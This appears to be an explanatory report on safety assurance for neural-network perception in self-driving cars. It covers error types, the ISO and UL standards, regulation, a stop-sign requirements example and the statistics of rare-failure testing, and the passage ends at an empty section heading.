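# Safety assurance of deep learning perception in self-driving cars, and the scenarios that resist measurement

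## How a self-driving car perceives the road, and how engineers describe its failures

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, accelerates and brakes without continuous control by a person. The computer needs a description of where the lanes run, what stands or moves in them, and where each moving thing is heading. Engineers call producing this description perception, and in current cars neural networks do most of it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the network on recorded examples instead of writing out its instructions by hand. A *learned perception component* is the part of the driving software that developers train in this way to identify objects or other facts about the scene from sensor data.

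Safety assurance means showing, through argument and evidence, that a product is safe enough to use. Car makers have long practised it on brakes, airbags and engine controllers, where an engineer can write down what each part should do and then check that it does. Components that learn their task from examples work in a way that doesn't fit this practice well.

### From a pedestrian to the brakes

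A woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second. Three kinds of sensor detect her. Cameras record incoming light, which shows colour, texture and the state of traffic lights. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. The lidar on the research car behind nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, captured up to about 1.39 million points a second, accurate to within two centimetres, according to the data-labelling company Scale AI. A commercial robotaxi carries more hardware. The sensor set that Waymo (2024) unveiled for its driverless taxis had 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with a range of up to 500 metres.

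The sensors overlap deliberately. Waymo (2026) describes the same generation of hardware as it entered driverless service, and reports that lidar and radar fill in when raindrops, road grime or ice spoil a camera's view. This is the company's own account, but the physics behind it is ordinary. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, and radar's radio waves pass through fog that scatters light.

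The signals enter the network as numbers, about 51 million for a 17-megapixel colour image, the size that Waymo's newest cameras take. In a typical design, the first layer multiplies small patches of these numbers by its weights (the adjustable numbers), adds up the products, sets negative sums to zero and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same, and so on through dozens of layers. Designs combine the sensors' data at different stages. *All You Need for Object Detection*, a survey by Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), groups systems by whether they merge raw data, intermediate results or each sensor's finished decisions.

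The output is a list of objects. The woman's entry might hold a box 0.6 metres wide and 1.7 metres high, a position 40.2 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the right, the label "pedestrian" and a confidence of 0.83. Confidence is a score between 0 and 1, and the software drops entries that score below a threshold the developers choose. A lower threshold keeps more real people on the list, but also more shadows and reflections mistaken for people. Ordinary training does not guarantee that 83 out of 100 boxes with a score of 0.83 contain a person, so the score may not be an accurate probability.

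Tracking software then matches each box with boxes from earlier moments, typically ten or more times a second, and calculates the object's velocity. Because detections can flicker from one moment to the next, the software usually treats an object as real only after several detections, and keeps it for a short while after they stop. Prediction software uses the track to estimate where the woman will go. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she will be in the middle of the car's path in about a second. Planning software compares possible trajectories and selects one that stops the car before it reaches her, and control software turns that trajectory into brake pressure.

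All this must happen while the car still has room to stop. Suppose that braking begins half a second after detection and then slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, a firm stop on a dry road. The car needs about 21 metres to stop after detection. It has 40, so perception can take about 1.4 seconds, in which the car travels roughly 19 metres, before a collision becomes unavoidable.

Waymo's working system follows the same outline with larger networks. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time into objects and other features. A second network draws on the general knowledge of Google's Gemini model to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Both feed a third network, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. A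 separate onboard layer checks those trajectories before the car follows them. In a post from August, Waymo (2026) acknowledges that models of the second kind are too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space, so the car still relies on the faster sensor-fusion network to detect the woman at the kerb.

The list of detected objects matters for assurance because it gives people and other software something to check. Some developers don't use the list as the main link between sensing and driving. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building single networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Even when a system produces the list, checking the trajectory guards mainly against bad plans. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, a checker that uses the same list will approve a trajectory that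 would hit her.

### What training puts into the network

Before training, the network's weights are random, so the boxes it produces are random too. To train it, people label recorded images with the right answers. In Waymo's public dataset, a camera label is an upright rectangle that fits tightly around the visible part of a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, with an identity number that links the object from one image to the next.

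Training repeats a short cycle. The network processes an image, a formula called the loss measures how far its output lies from the labels, and the training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. One common loss for the label is −ln *p*, where *p* is the confidence that the network assigned to the correct class. If it assigned 0.9 to "pedestrian", the loss is about 0.1; if it assigned 0.1, the loss is 2.3. With *L* for the loss, *w* for a weight and *η* for a small step size, the update is

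*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where the last term is the slope of the loss as that one weight changes. After a great many such steps the network's boxes agree with most of the labels.

No one writes down what a pedestrian is. The finished file contains weights, and no single weight stands for "has two legs" or "may step into the road". A reviewer can run the network on more images or use tools that highlight the pixels with the most influence on a particular result. Neither gives the reviewer a rule to compare with a requirement, whereas a line of ordinary code does.

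The closest thing to a definition of a class such as "pedestrian" is the labeling instructions given to annotators, which differ between datasets. *Mixed Signals* (Luo, 2025) puts electric scooters and hoverboards in a separate category. For its detection task, *nuScenes* (Caesar, 2020) counts adults, children, construction workers and police officers as "pedestrian" but excludes people in wheelchairs, in strollers or on personal mobility devices. A network trained for that task has no label for a wheelchair user. It may classify one as a pedestrian, because the upper body looks similar, or report nothing, without anyone having chosen either behavior.

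The examples also determine how much each kind of person counts in training. According to *data card nuScenes*, a summary sheet for the same collection, labellers drew 208,240 boxes around adults, 2,066 around children and 503 around wheelchair users. A network that detected every one of these adults but none of the children would still detect 99 per cent of the two groups combined. Adding examples is slow because labelling is mostly manual, and Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues note that recordings seldom contain the most important events, such as near-collisions or people crossing in poor light.

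### Four kinds of error, and why none has a fixed cost

A *missed detection* is a failure to report an object that is there. If the network misses the woman for three tenths of a second when she steps out at 40 metres, the lapse uses up about 4 metres of a 19-metre margin, and the car still stops in time. If she stepped out at 22 metres, the same lapse would mean the car hit her at about 23 km/h. The car's plan matters as much as the distance. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) recounts a case in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard, struck the person and stopped. The robotaxi's software then lost track of the pedestrian, and the car pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the person underneath it. Losing track of the pedestrian would have done no further harm if the car had stayed where it was.

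A *false detection* is a report of an object that is not there. The tracking software filters out a phantom pedestrian that appears 200 metres away in a single image, but one that persists 30 metres ahead on a motorway can make the car brake hard with a lorry behind it. Developers therefore cannot simply lower the confidence threshold until the system detects every real person, because that would also produce more false detections.

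In a *misclassification*, the network draws the box correctly but gives the object the wrong label. For example, it might label a man standing at the kerb as a post. If the car is waiting at a red light, the mistake changes nothing. If the car is about to pass him at 50 km/h with a metre to spare, the prediction software will expect him to stay still, as a post would, and the car will not slow down in case he steps out.

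*Misplacement* means that the box has the wrong position, size or heading. A one-metre position error hardly matters for a pedestrian in the middle of a wide pavement, but it can put the box for a pedestrian at the edge of the lane outside the car's computed path. Size errors can be just as serious. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. The sensors detected both halves of the bus, but the tracking software followed the front half and ignored the rear half, and the car drove into it. The same mistake would probably have gone unnoticed if the bus had been in the next lane.

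Even a careful count of errors is only part of what an engineer needs. The engineer also needs to know where each error occurs and what the car is about to do, neither of which the perception component controls.

### The vocabulary of safety

A car relies more on its software as its level of automation rises. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts systems into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Up to Level 2, a person must supervise throughout. From Level 3, the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged, though at Level 3 a person must take over on request. Driverless taxis are Level 4 systems, which need no human fallback but operate only under limited conditions.

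Those conditions form the *operational design domain*, or ODD, which covers the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic in which a system is designed to work. A human driver can see that the fog has become too thick and pull off the road. Koopman and Widen point out that a car without a human driver must itself detect that it is leaving its ODD and respond safely. Its perception system must therefore monitor these conditions as well as other road users. Engineers describe particular situations within an ODD as *scenarios*. A scenario is a stretch of driving defined by its setting, the road users in it and how they move over time. The woman at the kerb is one scenario, and the same woman at dusk behind a parked van is another.

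A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. For driving systems, the term usually refers to the behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as failing to brake for a person. A missed detection is one possible cause of that hazard. *Risk* combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, so engineers may worry more about a very rare death than about frequent scraped bumpers. No design removes all risk, and the risk that remains after every safety measure is called *residual risk*. The usual automotive definition of safety is the absence of *unreasonable* risk, meaning risk that society does not accept. Koopman and Widen find this vocabulary too narrow because it centres on injury from a vehicle's own behaviour. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of interference by robotaxis, many of which involved no crash, and a car that stops in front of a fire engine as a precaution can still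 lead to someone's death.

Harm can begin with a *breakdown*, such as a snapped cable, a failed memory chip or a crashed program, or with a weakness in a system that is working exactly as built. Engineers call such a weakness a *functional insufficiency*. It may lie in the specification (nobody stated what the car should do about a person lying in the road) or in performance (the camera cannot resolve a distant dark coat). A *triggering condition* is the feature of a scenario, such as low sun or spray from a lorry, that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour. The crash into the jointed bus looks like a functional insufficiency triggered by a vehicle that bends.

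The distinction matters because the established remedies for breakdowns work poorly on a network's mistakes. An engineer can fit a spare in case a chip fails, and can test a thousand chips to see how often they fail. But every copy of a network makes the same mistake on the same image, so a spare copy doesn't help and testing a thousand copies reveals no more than testing one. Using different kinds of sensors helps more, since low sun can blind a camera but not a radar. However, if the data contain few people in wheelchairs, the training for every sensor will include few examples of them.

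*Verification* means checking whether a system meets its written requirements, such as detecting standing adults out to 80 metres in daylight. *Validation* means checking whether a system that meets them is safe enough on the roads where people will use it. Both are difficult for a learned perception component, because no requirement can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like, and cars keep encountering pedestrians whom nobody described.

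The results go into a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The reasoning inside it is the *assurance argument*. Several standards require a safety case, and so does the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). For common situations, a safety case can cite counts, such as how many pedestrians crossed in daylight and how many the system missed. Other situations are too rare, too open-ended or too ambiguous for a count to mean much, but the car will still meet some of them. What evidence could justify trusting a learned perception component in those situations?

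## What the standards require of a learned perception component

Manufacturers usually consult five documents first: ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and UL 4600, from the American standards body UL. Together they cover how to specify, build, test and monitor a car that contains a learned perception component. Manufacturers must work out for themselves how often that component may miss a pedestrian.

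### ISO 26262: when something breaks

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers list these hazards and rate each one on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure, from E1 to E4, reflects how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm. Controllability, from C0 to C3, reflects how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid that harm.

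A table turns these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Hazards below level A are labelled QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary quality control is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table from the 2018 edition. If the three digits add up to 10, the level is D; 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. Suppose a driverless car's brakes fail as the woman steps off the kerb. The impact could kill her (S3), pedestrians are near the road on almost every city journey (E4), and nobody is at the wheel to intervene (C3), so the total is 10 and the hazard is ASIL D.

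The level determines how much engineers must do to control the hazard. For the hardware around a neural network, that can mean checking the memory for corrupted weights or detecting a camera that has stopped sending images, but such measures don't correct the network's own mistakes. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. They also note that the standard doesn't explicitly require anyone to add up the risks from separate hazards, so a car could pass on every hazard without anyone calculating the total risk.

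Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm give an example of a hazard that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 treat differently. A driver-assistance feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The researchers rate the hazard S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6, or QM under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448 the same hazard needs further assessment, because someone could be hurt and the situation is not controllable in general.

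### ISO 21448: when everything works and the car is still dangerous

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It keeps the definitions of safety and risk from ISO 26262 but applies them to functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that expose them.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The woman crossing in clear daylight is a known scenario, and it is not hazardous if the network detects her reliably. The woman in a dark coat against low sun is a known hazardous scenario once a test has shown that the camera fails to detect her. Other scenarios are unknown because nobody has thought of them, and the car would behave hazardously in some of these and safely in the rest. Engineers try to shrink both hazardous groups. They search for unknown scenarios,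 and when they find a hazardous one, they improve the system or exclude the scenario from the ODD. They can't list the unknown hazardous scenarios that remain, because any scenario they could list would already be known.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, go through the standard clause by clause. Engineers specify the system, identify hazardous behaviours of the whole vehicle and set an acceptance criterion for the residual risk. They then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, modify the system where necessary and plan the tests. Some tests target known hazardous scenarios. Others, such as exploratory drives and long-term fleet trials, are meant to show that the risk from unknown ones is also acceptable. After release, the manufacturer must keep checking whether its risk estimate was right.

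The manufacturer chooses the basis for the acceptance criterion. It may argue that the new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces, that the system prevents more harm than it causes (a "positive risk balance"), or that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The standard also mentions minimum endogenous mortality, a principle that compares the risk a technology adds with people's lowest natural death rate.

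An annex to the standard shows how this can produce a number. Automatic emergency braking sometimes brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and a following car may then hit the vehicle from behind. The example requires such braking to be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If *M* is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year and *A* is the number of rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

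*B* = *M* / *A*

Suppose a country's vehicles travel 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions. *B* is then 2 million kilometres, and the system may brake needlessly at most once in that distance, or less often if the manufacturer adds a safety factor. Betschinske and colleagues note that this limit is strict in one respect, because most needless braking doesn't end in a collision. It is also lenient, because it overstates the benefit of emergency braking by ignoring the rear-end collisions that braking can't prevent.

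Needless braking is a convenient case because it is easy to recognise and can be compared with national statistics. For other hazards, the manufacturer must still show that its tests cover enough of the relevant scenarios, and must justify its own definition of "enough". Koopman and Widen object that the standard assumes engineers can write a complete enough specification before the car goes on the road.

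### The newer documents

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its first document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO can publish a PAS (Publicly Available Specification) faster than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on battery monitoring, places both the AI model and the AI system around it in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. It describes the first task as deciding where ISO 26262 still applies and where engineers need to tailor it using ISO/PAS 8800.

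Analysing the hazards of the whole vehicle is outside that scope. Engineers do this under the older standards and pass the resulting requirements down to the AI system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this approach assumes there are targets for individual components, when nobody has yet derived them for Level 3 cars.

According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), AI has so many uses in vehicles, and the technology changes so quickly, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for achieving an acceptably low residual risk. The document focuses instead on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. A manufacturer could therefore follow every clause and still have to persuade an assessor that its pedestrian detector is good enough.

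ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving systems as a whole, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. ISO was still preparing ISO/TS 5083 when ISO/PAS 8800 came out. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a 2025 publication. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft that suggested about as much real-world test driving for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems, even though only Level 2 systems have a constant supervisor. They add that deriving the test distance for higher levels by the usual Level 2 method gives an infeasible amount of driving. The draft's suggestion looks more like a judgement about what manufacturers can manage than one derived from an acceptable level of risk.

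UL 4600 is a standard for the whole autonomous vehicle, centred on the safety case. Koopman, who helped to write it, and Widen explain that it counts damage to property and the environment as losses, as well as injuries to people. It strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. It also contains long lists of prompts covering unusual conditions that the writers of a safety case might forget. However, a system is "safe" under UL 4600 if its risk is acceptable as defined in the safety case, so the writers have considerable freedom to decide what counts as acceptable.

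Loba and colleagues discuss how the choice of standard can affect the order of work. Engineers can read ISO 26262 as allowing them to assemble the safety case just before release, whereas UL 4600 lends itself to building the product around the case. They warn that engineers who collect evidence first tend to build their argument around whatever evidence they have.

### Which rules are binding

ISO and UL standards do not bind manufacturers by themselves, but they can matter in court. Loba and colleagues argue that a structured safety argument is now the state of the art, and that having one lowers the risk that a court will find a product defective. Binding requirements come from national law and, in many countries, from type approval, in which a public authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it.

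The European Union has had binding rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. For driverless vehicles in particular uses, these rules cap registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which took effect in March 2026 and applies directly in every member state, adds requirements for automated valet parking so that the EU can lift the cap for that use first.

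The valet-parking rules are binding, but they leave the difficult question about perception open. The manufacturer must specify the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object in the car's path, for example behind a curve or on a ramp, and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing. If a system could detect adults but not toddlers, the definition on its own would let the manufacturer specify an adult. The car may travel at no more than 30 km/h, and a separate clause requires it to avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in its path. That clause would cover the toddler, but no finite number of tests can show that a car will avoid every collision.

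The United Nations forum that sets vehicle rules voted for two texts in June 2026, and neither yet binds manufacturers directly. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement through which countries recognise one another's type approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, and countries may incorporate it into their own law, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years.

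In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the two drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The same source's summary of the global regulation says manufacturers will still have to test in simulation, on tracks and in real-world driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also reports that the forum's agenda for November 2026 includes a guidance document that covers how to structure the safety case, and that a draft of it introduces no new obligations.

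The United States doesn't require type approval. Koopman and Widen explain that the country's road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), enforces tests designed mainly for conventional vehicles and can require a recall when a defect poses an unreasonable risk. NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency is accepting comments on an update until 31 July 2027.

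### A stop sign becomes a set of requirements

ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most detailed account of what a manufacturer should do with a learned component, even where no law requires manufacturers to follow it. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies much of the process to a stop-sign detector. Hawkins specialises in safety cases at the University of York, and the British standards body BSI published the example. Stop signs are about the easiest case for perception because regulations fix their shape, colour and wording. Any difficulty in specifying a stop-sign detector is therefore likely to be greater for a pedestrian detector.

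The first step is to define the *input space*, meaning everything the component may receive. Hawkins describes it both as a set of road conditions, based on the ODD, and as a set of data characteristics, such as image size and resolution. Software ahead of the network may reject an image that is too dark or noisy, and the car can then switch to a safe state. Engineers may therefore assume that the network receives reasonably clean images, provided the filter catches the bad ones. They must judge how finely to describe the road conditions. They add detail as they learn which features affect the network, so the description will omit any feature that nobody suspects.

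The *AI safety requirements* come next. ISO/PAS 8800 requires engineers to trace each one either to a requirement, assumption or critical scenario identified earlier, or to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. Hawkins starts from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which comes from the safety analysis of the whole vehicle, but doesn't give the number. If one miss were permitted and the car passed 500 stop signs over that distance, it could miss 0.2% of them. Engineers can strictly derive only the division. Someone has to judge that one miss is acceptable and estimate the number of signs, which will be much higher in a residential area than on a motorway.

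The network processes individual camera images, or frames, so the limit has to apply to frames as well. Hawkins takes account of the frame rate, how many detections the decision software needs, the car's maximum speed and its braking on a bad surface. The network must therefore detect a stop sign, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the car's planned path. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds. If the camera supplies ten frames a second, the network processes 58 frames in that time and may miss the sign in about three of them.

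Engineers can calculate the 80 metres from assumptions about speed and braking, but the 95% is harder to justify. Hawkins does not show how to calculate it from the permitted number of missed signs. A detector that found 19 of 20 signs in every frame and always missed the same one would also score 95%.

A second requirement limits false detections. Where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this would allow false detections in up to 99% of frames, which can't be the intention. Hawkins may mean that the network must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames. At ten frames a second, that would still allow a false detection about every ten seconds, and other software would have to filter these out. Or the 99% may refer to the network's confidence score, in which case a false detection with a score of 0.98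 would be acceptable. These readings lead to different tests, so the engineers would have to choose one before writing a pass criterion.

The third requirement is that the system place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins explains that a limit is needed because the car may brake on a motorway if it misplaces a sign that applies only to traffic leaving it. The limit depends on assumptions about road layouts, and the example doesn't show why it should be 1.2 metres instead of one or two.

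### From metres on the road to a score of 0.90

Developers need a target they can calculate from labelled images. Hawkins uses mean average precision (mAP), a single score from 0 to 1 that combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it locates them. The network must score at least 0.90 on stop signs. mAP represents all three earlier requirements, but the 0.90 threshold can't be derived from them arithmetically, so developers have to justify it as an acceptable trade-off.

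Placement is the hardest part to justify. To calculate mAP, developers compare the network's box with the labelled box using *intersection over union*, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This measures overlap in the image, not metres on the road. Hawkins asks developers to show that a box with too little overlap also breaks the 1.2-metre limit, but for safety they need to show the converse, that every box that breaks the limit has too little overlap.

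A bounding box can fit a sign closely and still lead to a distance error above the limit. Suppose the software estimates a sign's distance from its apparent size, and the network draws a box that is 5% too narrow and 5% too short around a sign 80 metres away. The overlap is still about 0.90, but the estimated distance is 84 metres, an error more than three times the limit. Information from a map or another sensor could correct the error, but the developers would then need to include that in their justification.

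A second machine-learning requirement lists the conditions in which the network must reach 0.90. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high, and glare may be absent or come from one of three angles. Ambient light, obscuration (up to half the sign) and damage to the sign have three levels each. The list, which Hawkins calls simplified, allows 1,728 combinations. Engineers draw it up from their knowledge of the ODD and of the network's weaknesses. This version omits snow and doesn't specify how far a person could see in "high" fog.

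### Data and design

ISO/PAS 8800 treats data requirements as safety requirements. A manufacturer must plan how it will collect, check and maintain its datasets, analyse how gaps in the data could cause the network to break a safety requirement, and link each data requirement to the safety requirement it derives from.

In the example, the images must represent what the car's own camera will capture, and the signs must be ones used on British roads. Labellers must draw each box around the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. Each kind of sign must appear equally often, and the data must include every viable combination of conditions.

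The data Hawkins then uses don't meet all these requirements at first. They are about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, taken on German roads with a different camera. The developers remove signs that aren't relevant in Britain, and accept the camera because its resolution is identical and its performance comparable. There are too few images of certain wildlife warnings, so they merge these into one class. There are also too few images with heavy rain, so they generate some artificially and check a random sample of the results.

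Each fix depends on a judgement. Merging the wildlife signs makes the classes more equal in size but gives the network no more examples of any particular sign. A person can tell whether artificial rain looks realistic, but checking whether it affects the network in the same way as real rain would require real images of heavy rain, which the developers lacked.

For the *design measures*, the manufacturer must justify its choice of AI technology and show that its measures, in the system's architecture or in the way developers build it, reduce the risk from the remaining errors. Hawkins's car has several parallel channels of information, so it doesn't rely on the camera alone. The developers start with YOLO, a common type of object detector, and with weights from an autonomous lorry, assuming that the two vehicles encounter sufficiently similar scenes. They train many versions and keep those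 that meet both machine-learning requirements on a set of images reserved for internal tests. From these they select the version with the best trade-off between missed and false detections, which requires weighing the consequences of missing a sign in one frame against those of reporting one that isn't there.

### The fog test

For verification, ISO/PAS 8800 requires every test of an AI component to have a pass/fail criterion. The manufacturer must test components separately where possible and then test the integrated system. The manufacturer must also look for evidence that the system does nothing unintended, which is harder to define a pass/fail criterion for.

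In the example, people who had no part in development assemble the verification images. They include extra images from the extremes of the listed conditions. On experts' advice, they also add images that combine conditions known to have troubled human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

Fog is a particular concern for this camera, and the network is meant to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. To check this, the testers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images until the network no longer meets its requirements. They use DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification (mathematical proof about a network's behaviour). The selected network keeps its mean average precision (mAP) at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

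This measurement gives the haze level at which the network stops meeting its target on these images, but it doesn't yet show that the car can drive safely in fog. Haze level 0.5 is a setting in the image-altering software, and Hawkins doesn't convert it into a distance at which a driver could still see a sign. He also doesn't report how well human drivers did on the same images. The testers therefore have to assume that artificial haze affects the network as fog does, and judge which of the four fog levels in the requirement corresponds to 0.5. If it corresponds to "medium", the network fails the requirement, which extends to "high".

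After a failure at this stage, Hawkins suggests that engineers could improve the data or design, or return to the vehicle-level analysis and limit the system to operating only up to a certain level of fog. Measuring the fog would then be another perception task, with its own errors.

### After the test

Once tests have shown where a network fails, engineers use *safety analysis* to look for the causes. Abbaspour and colleagues list several established methods, including fault tree analysis, which works back from a harmful event to its possible causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forward from a possible fault to its consequences. If a network misses signs in haze, the cause might be too few foggy images in the training data, or a filter that lets through images it should reject. Engineers then use the results to revise the requirements, the data and the design.

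Abbaspour and colleagues also show how difficult it can be to connect a component's requirements to the safety of the vehicle. For the software that detects whether a car is on a motorway, they propose at most one false classification in ten hours of driving. Their example of a vehicle-level target is at most one undesired event, such as a collision or an unsafe exit from the ODD, in a million kilometres. At 100 km/h, ten hours of driving covers 1,000 kilometres, so the software may make 1,000 errors in a million kilometres. Both limits can be met only if the rest of the system or the driver catches at least 999 of every 1,000 errors. They present the requirements as a proof of concept, and propose to measure the resulting risk in tests and tighten the thresholds until the risk meets the target. That requires enough testing to observe events that happen once in a million kilometres.

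*Field monitoring* continues after release, and the BSI example doesn't cover it. ISO/PAS 8800 includes clauses on collecting field data, evaluating new risks and periodically re-examining the assurance argument. If the manufacturer retrains the network, it must approve the new version before putting it into cars, as Abbaspour and colleagues explain. A car that misses a stop sign has no record of the miss, so the manufacturer will find out only if a map, another sensor or a person shows that the sign was there.

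All this evidence goes into the *assurance argument*. Hawkins, who had earlier helped develop AMLAS, a method for arguing the safety of machine learning, builds the argument in five parts as the work proceeds. ISO covers "The role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments" in clause 8.6. The stop-sign example shows why an argument needs both. The 0.90 score is a quantitative target, which the testers can check to several decimal places. The claims that German images can represent British roads and that artificial haze resembles fog are qualitative arguments. If an assessor rejects the claim about haze, the fog result no longer supports any conclusion about the road, however accurately the testers measured it.

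## Statistical theory: how much testing a claim about rare failures needs

Hawkins's stop-sign example starts from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Before a manufacturer can claim that a detector stays within such a limit, someone has to calculate how many signs the detector must pass without missing one. For failures that kill people, this testing usually requires more driving than a developer can do before release.

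### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian with probability *p* in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The detector gets through one encounter with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the true miss rate is below *p*, testers need a run of successes so long that a detector with miss rate *p* would have at most a 1 − *C* chance of managing it:

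(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Take logarithms and divide by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, *n* is about 3/*p* at 95% confidence. Showing that a miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss.

Betschinske and colleagues give the ISO 21448 formula for events counted by distance. The required distance without an event is −ln(1 − *C*) divided by the acceptable rate, where *C* is the confidence level. If the acceptable rate is one needless braking per 2 million kilometres, 95% confidence requires about 6 million kilometres without any. The standard sets no minimum confidence, and its example uses 67%, which would reduce the distance to about 2.2 million kilometres.

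At 95% confidence, a detector exactly at the limit would still pass one such test in twenty by luck, and a pass does not mean there is a 95% chance that the detector is good enough. The test also fails many good detectors. One with half the permitted miss rate passes only about 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it about 74%. After a miss, the testers can't keep driving until the average looks better, because that would give a bad detector extra chances to pass. They must start again, or plan from the outset to allow one miss, which raises the amount of testing needed from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*.

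Sequential tests, which allow a decision at any point as the data come in, avoid the restarts but rarely shorten the minimum distance. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that at 99% confidence, a standard sequential test can finish in less than the zero-failure distance only if the testers accept a chance of roughly 92% or more that they will reject a system that meets its target.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to the record of human drivers in the United States.

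| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event needed to show a rate no higher | Miles needed to estimate the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

All the distances are for 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. The distances in the last column are so much larger because estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, which for the death rate means about 96 deaths involving the cars. Crashes and injuries are much easier to count, so records of cars in service can provide more information about them.

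### One rare scenario

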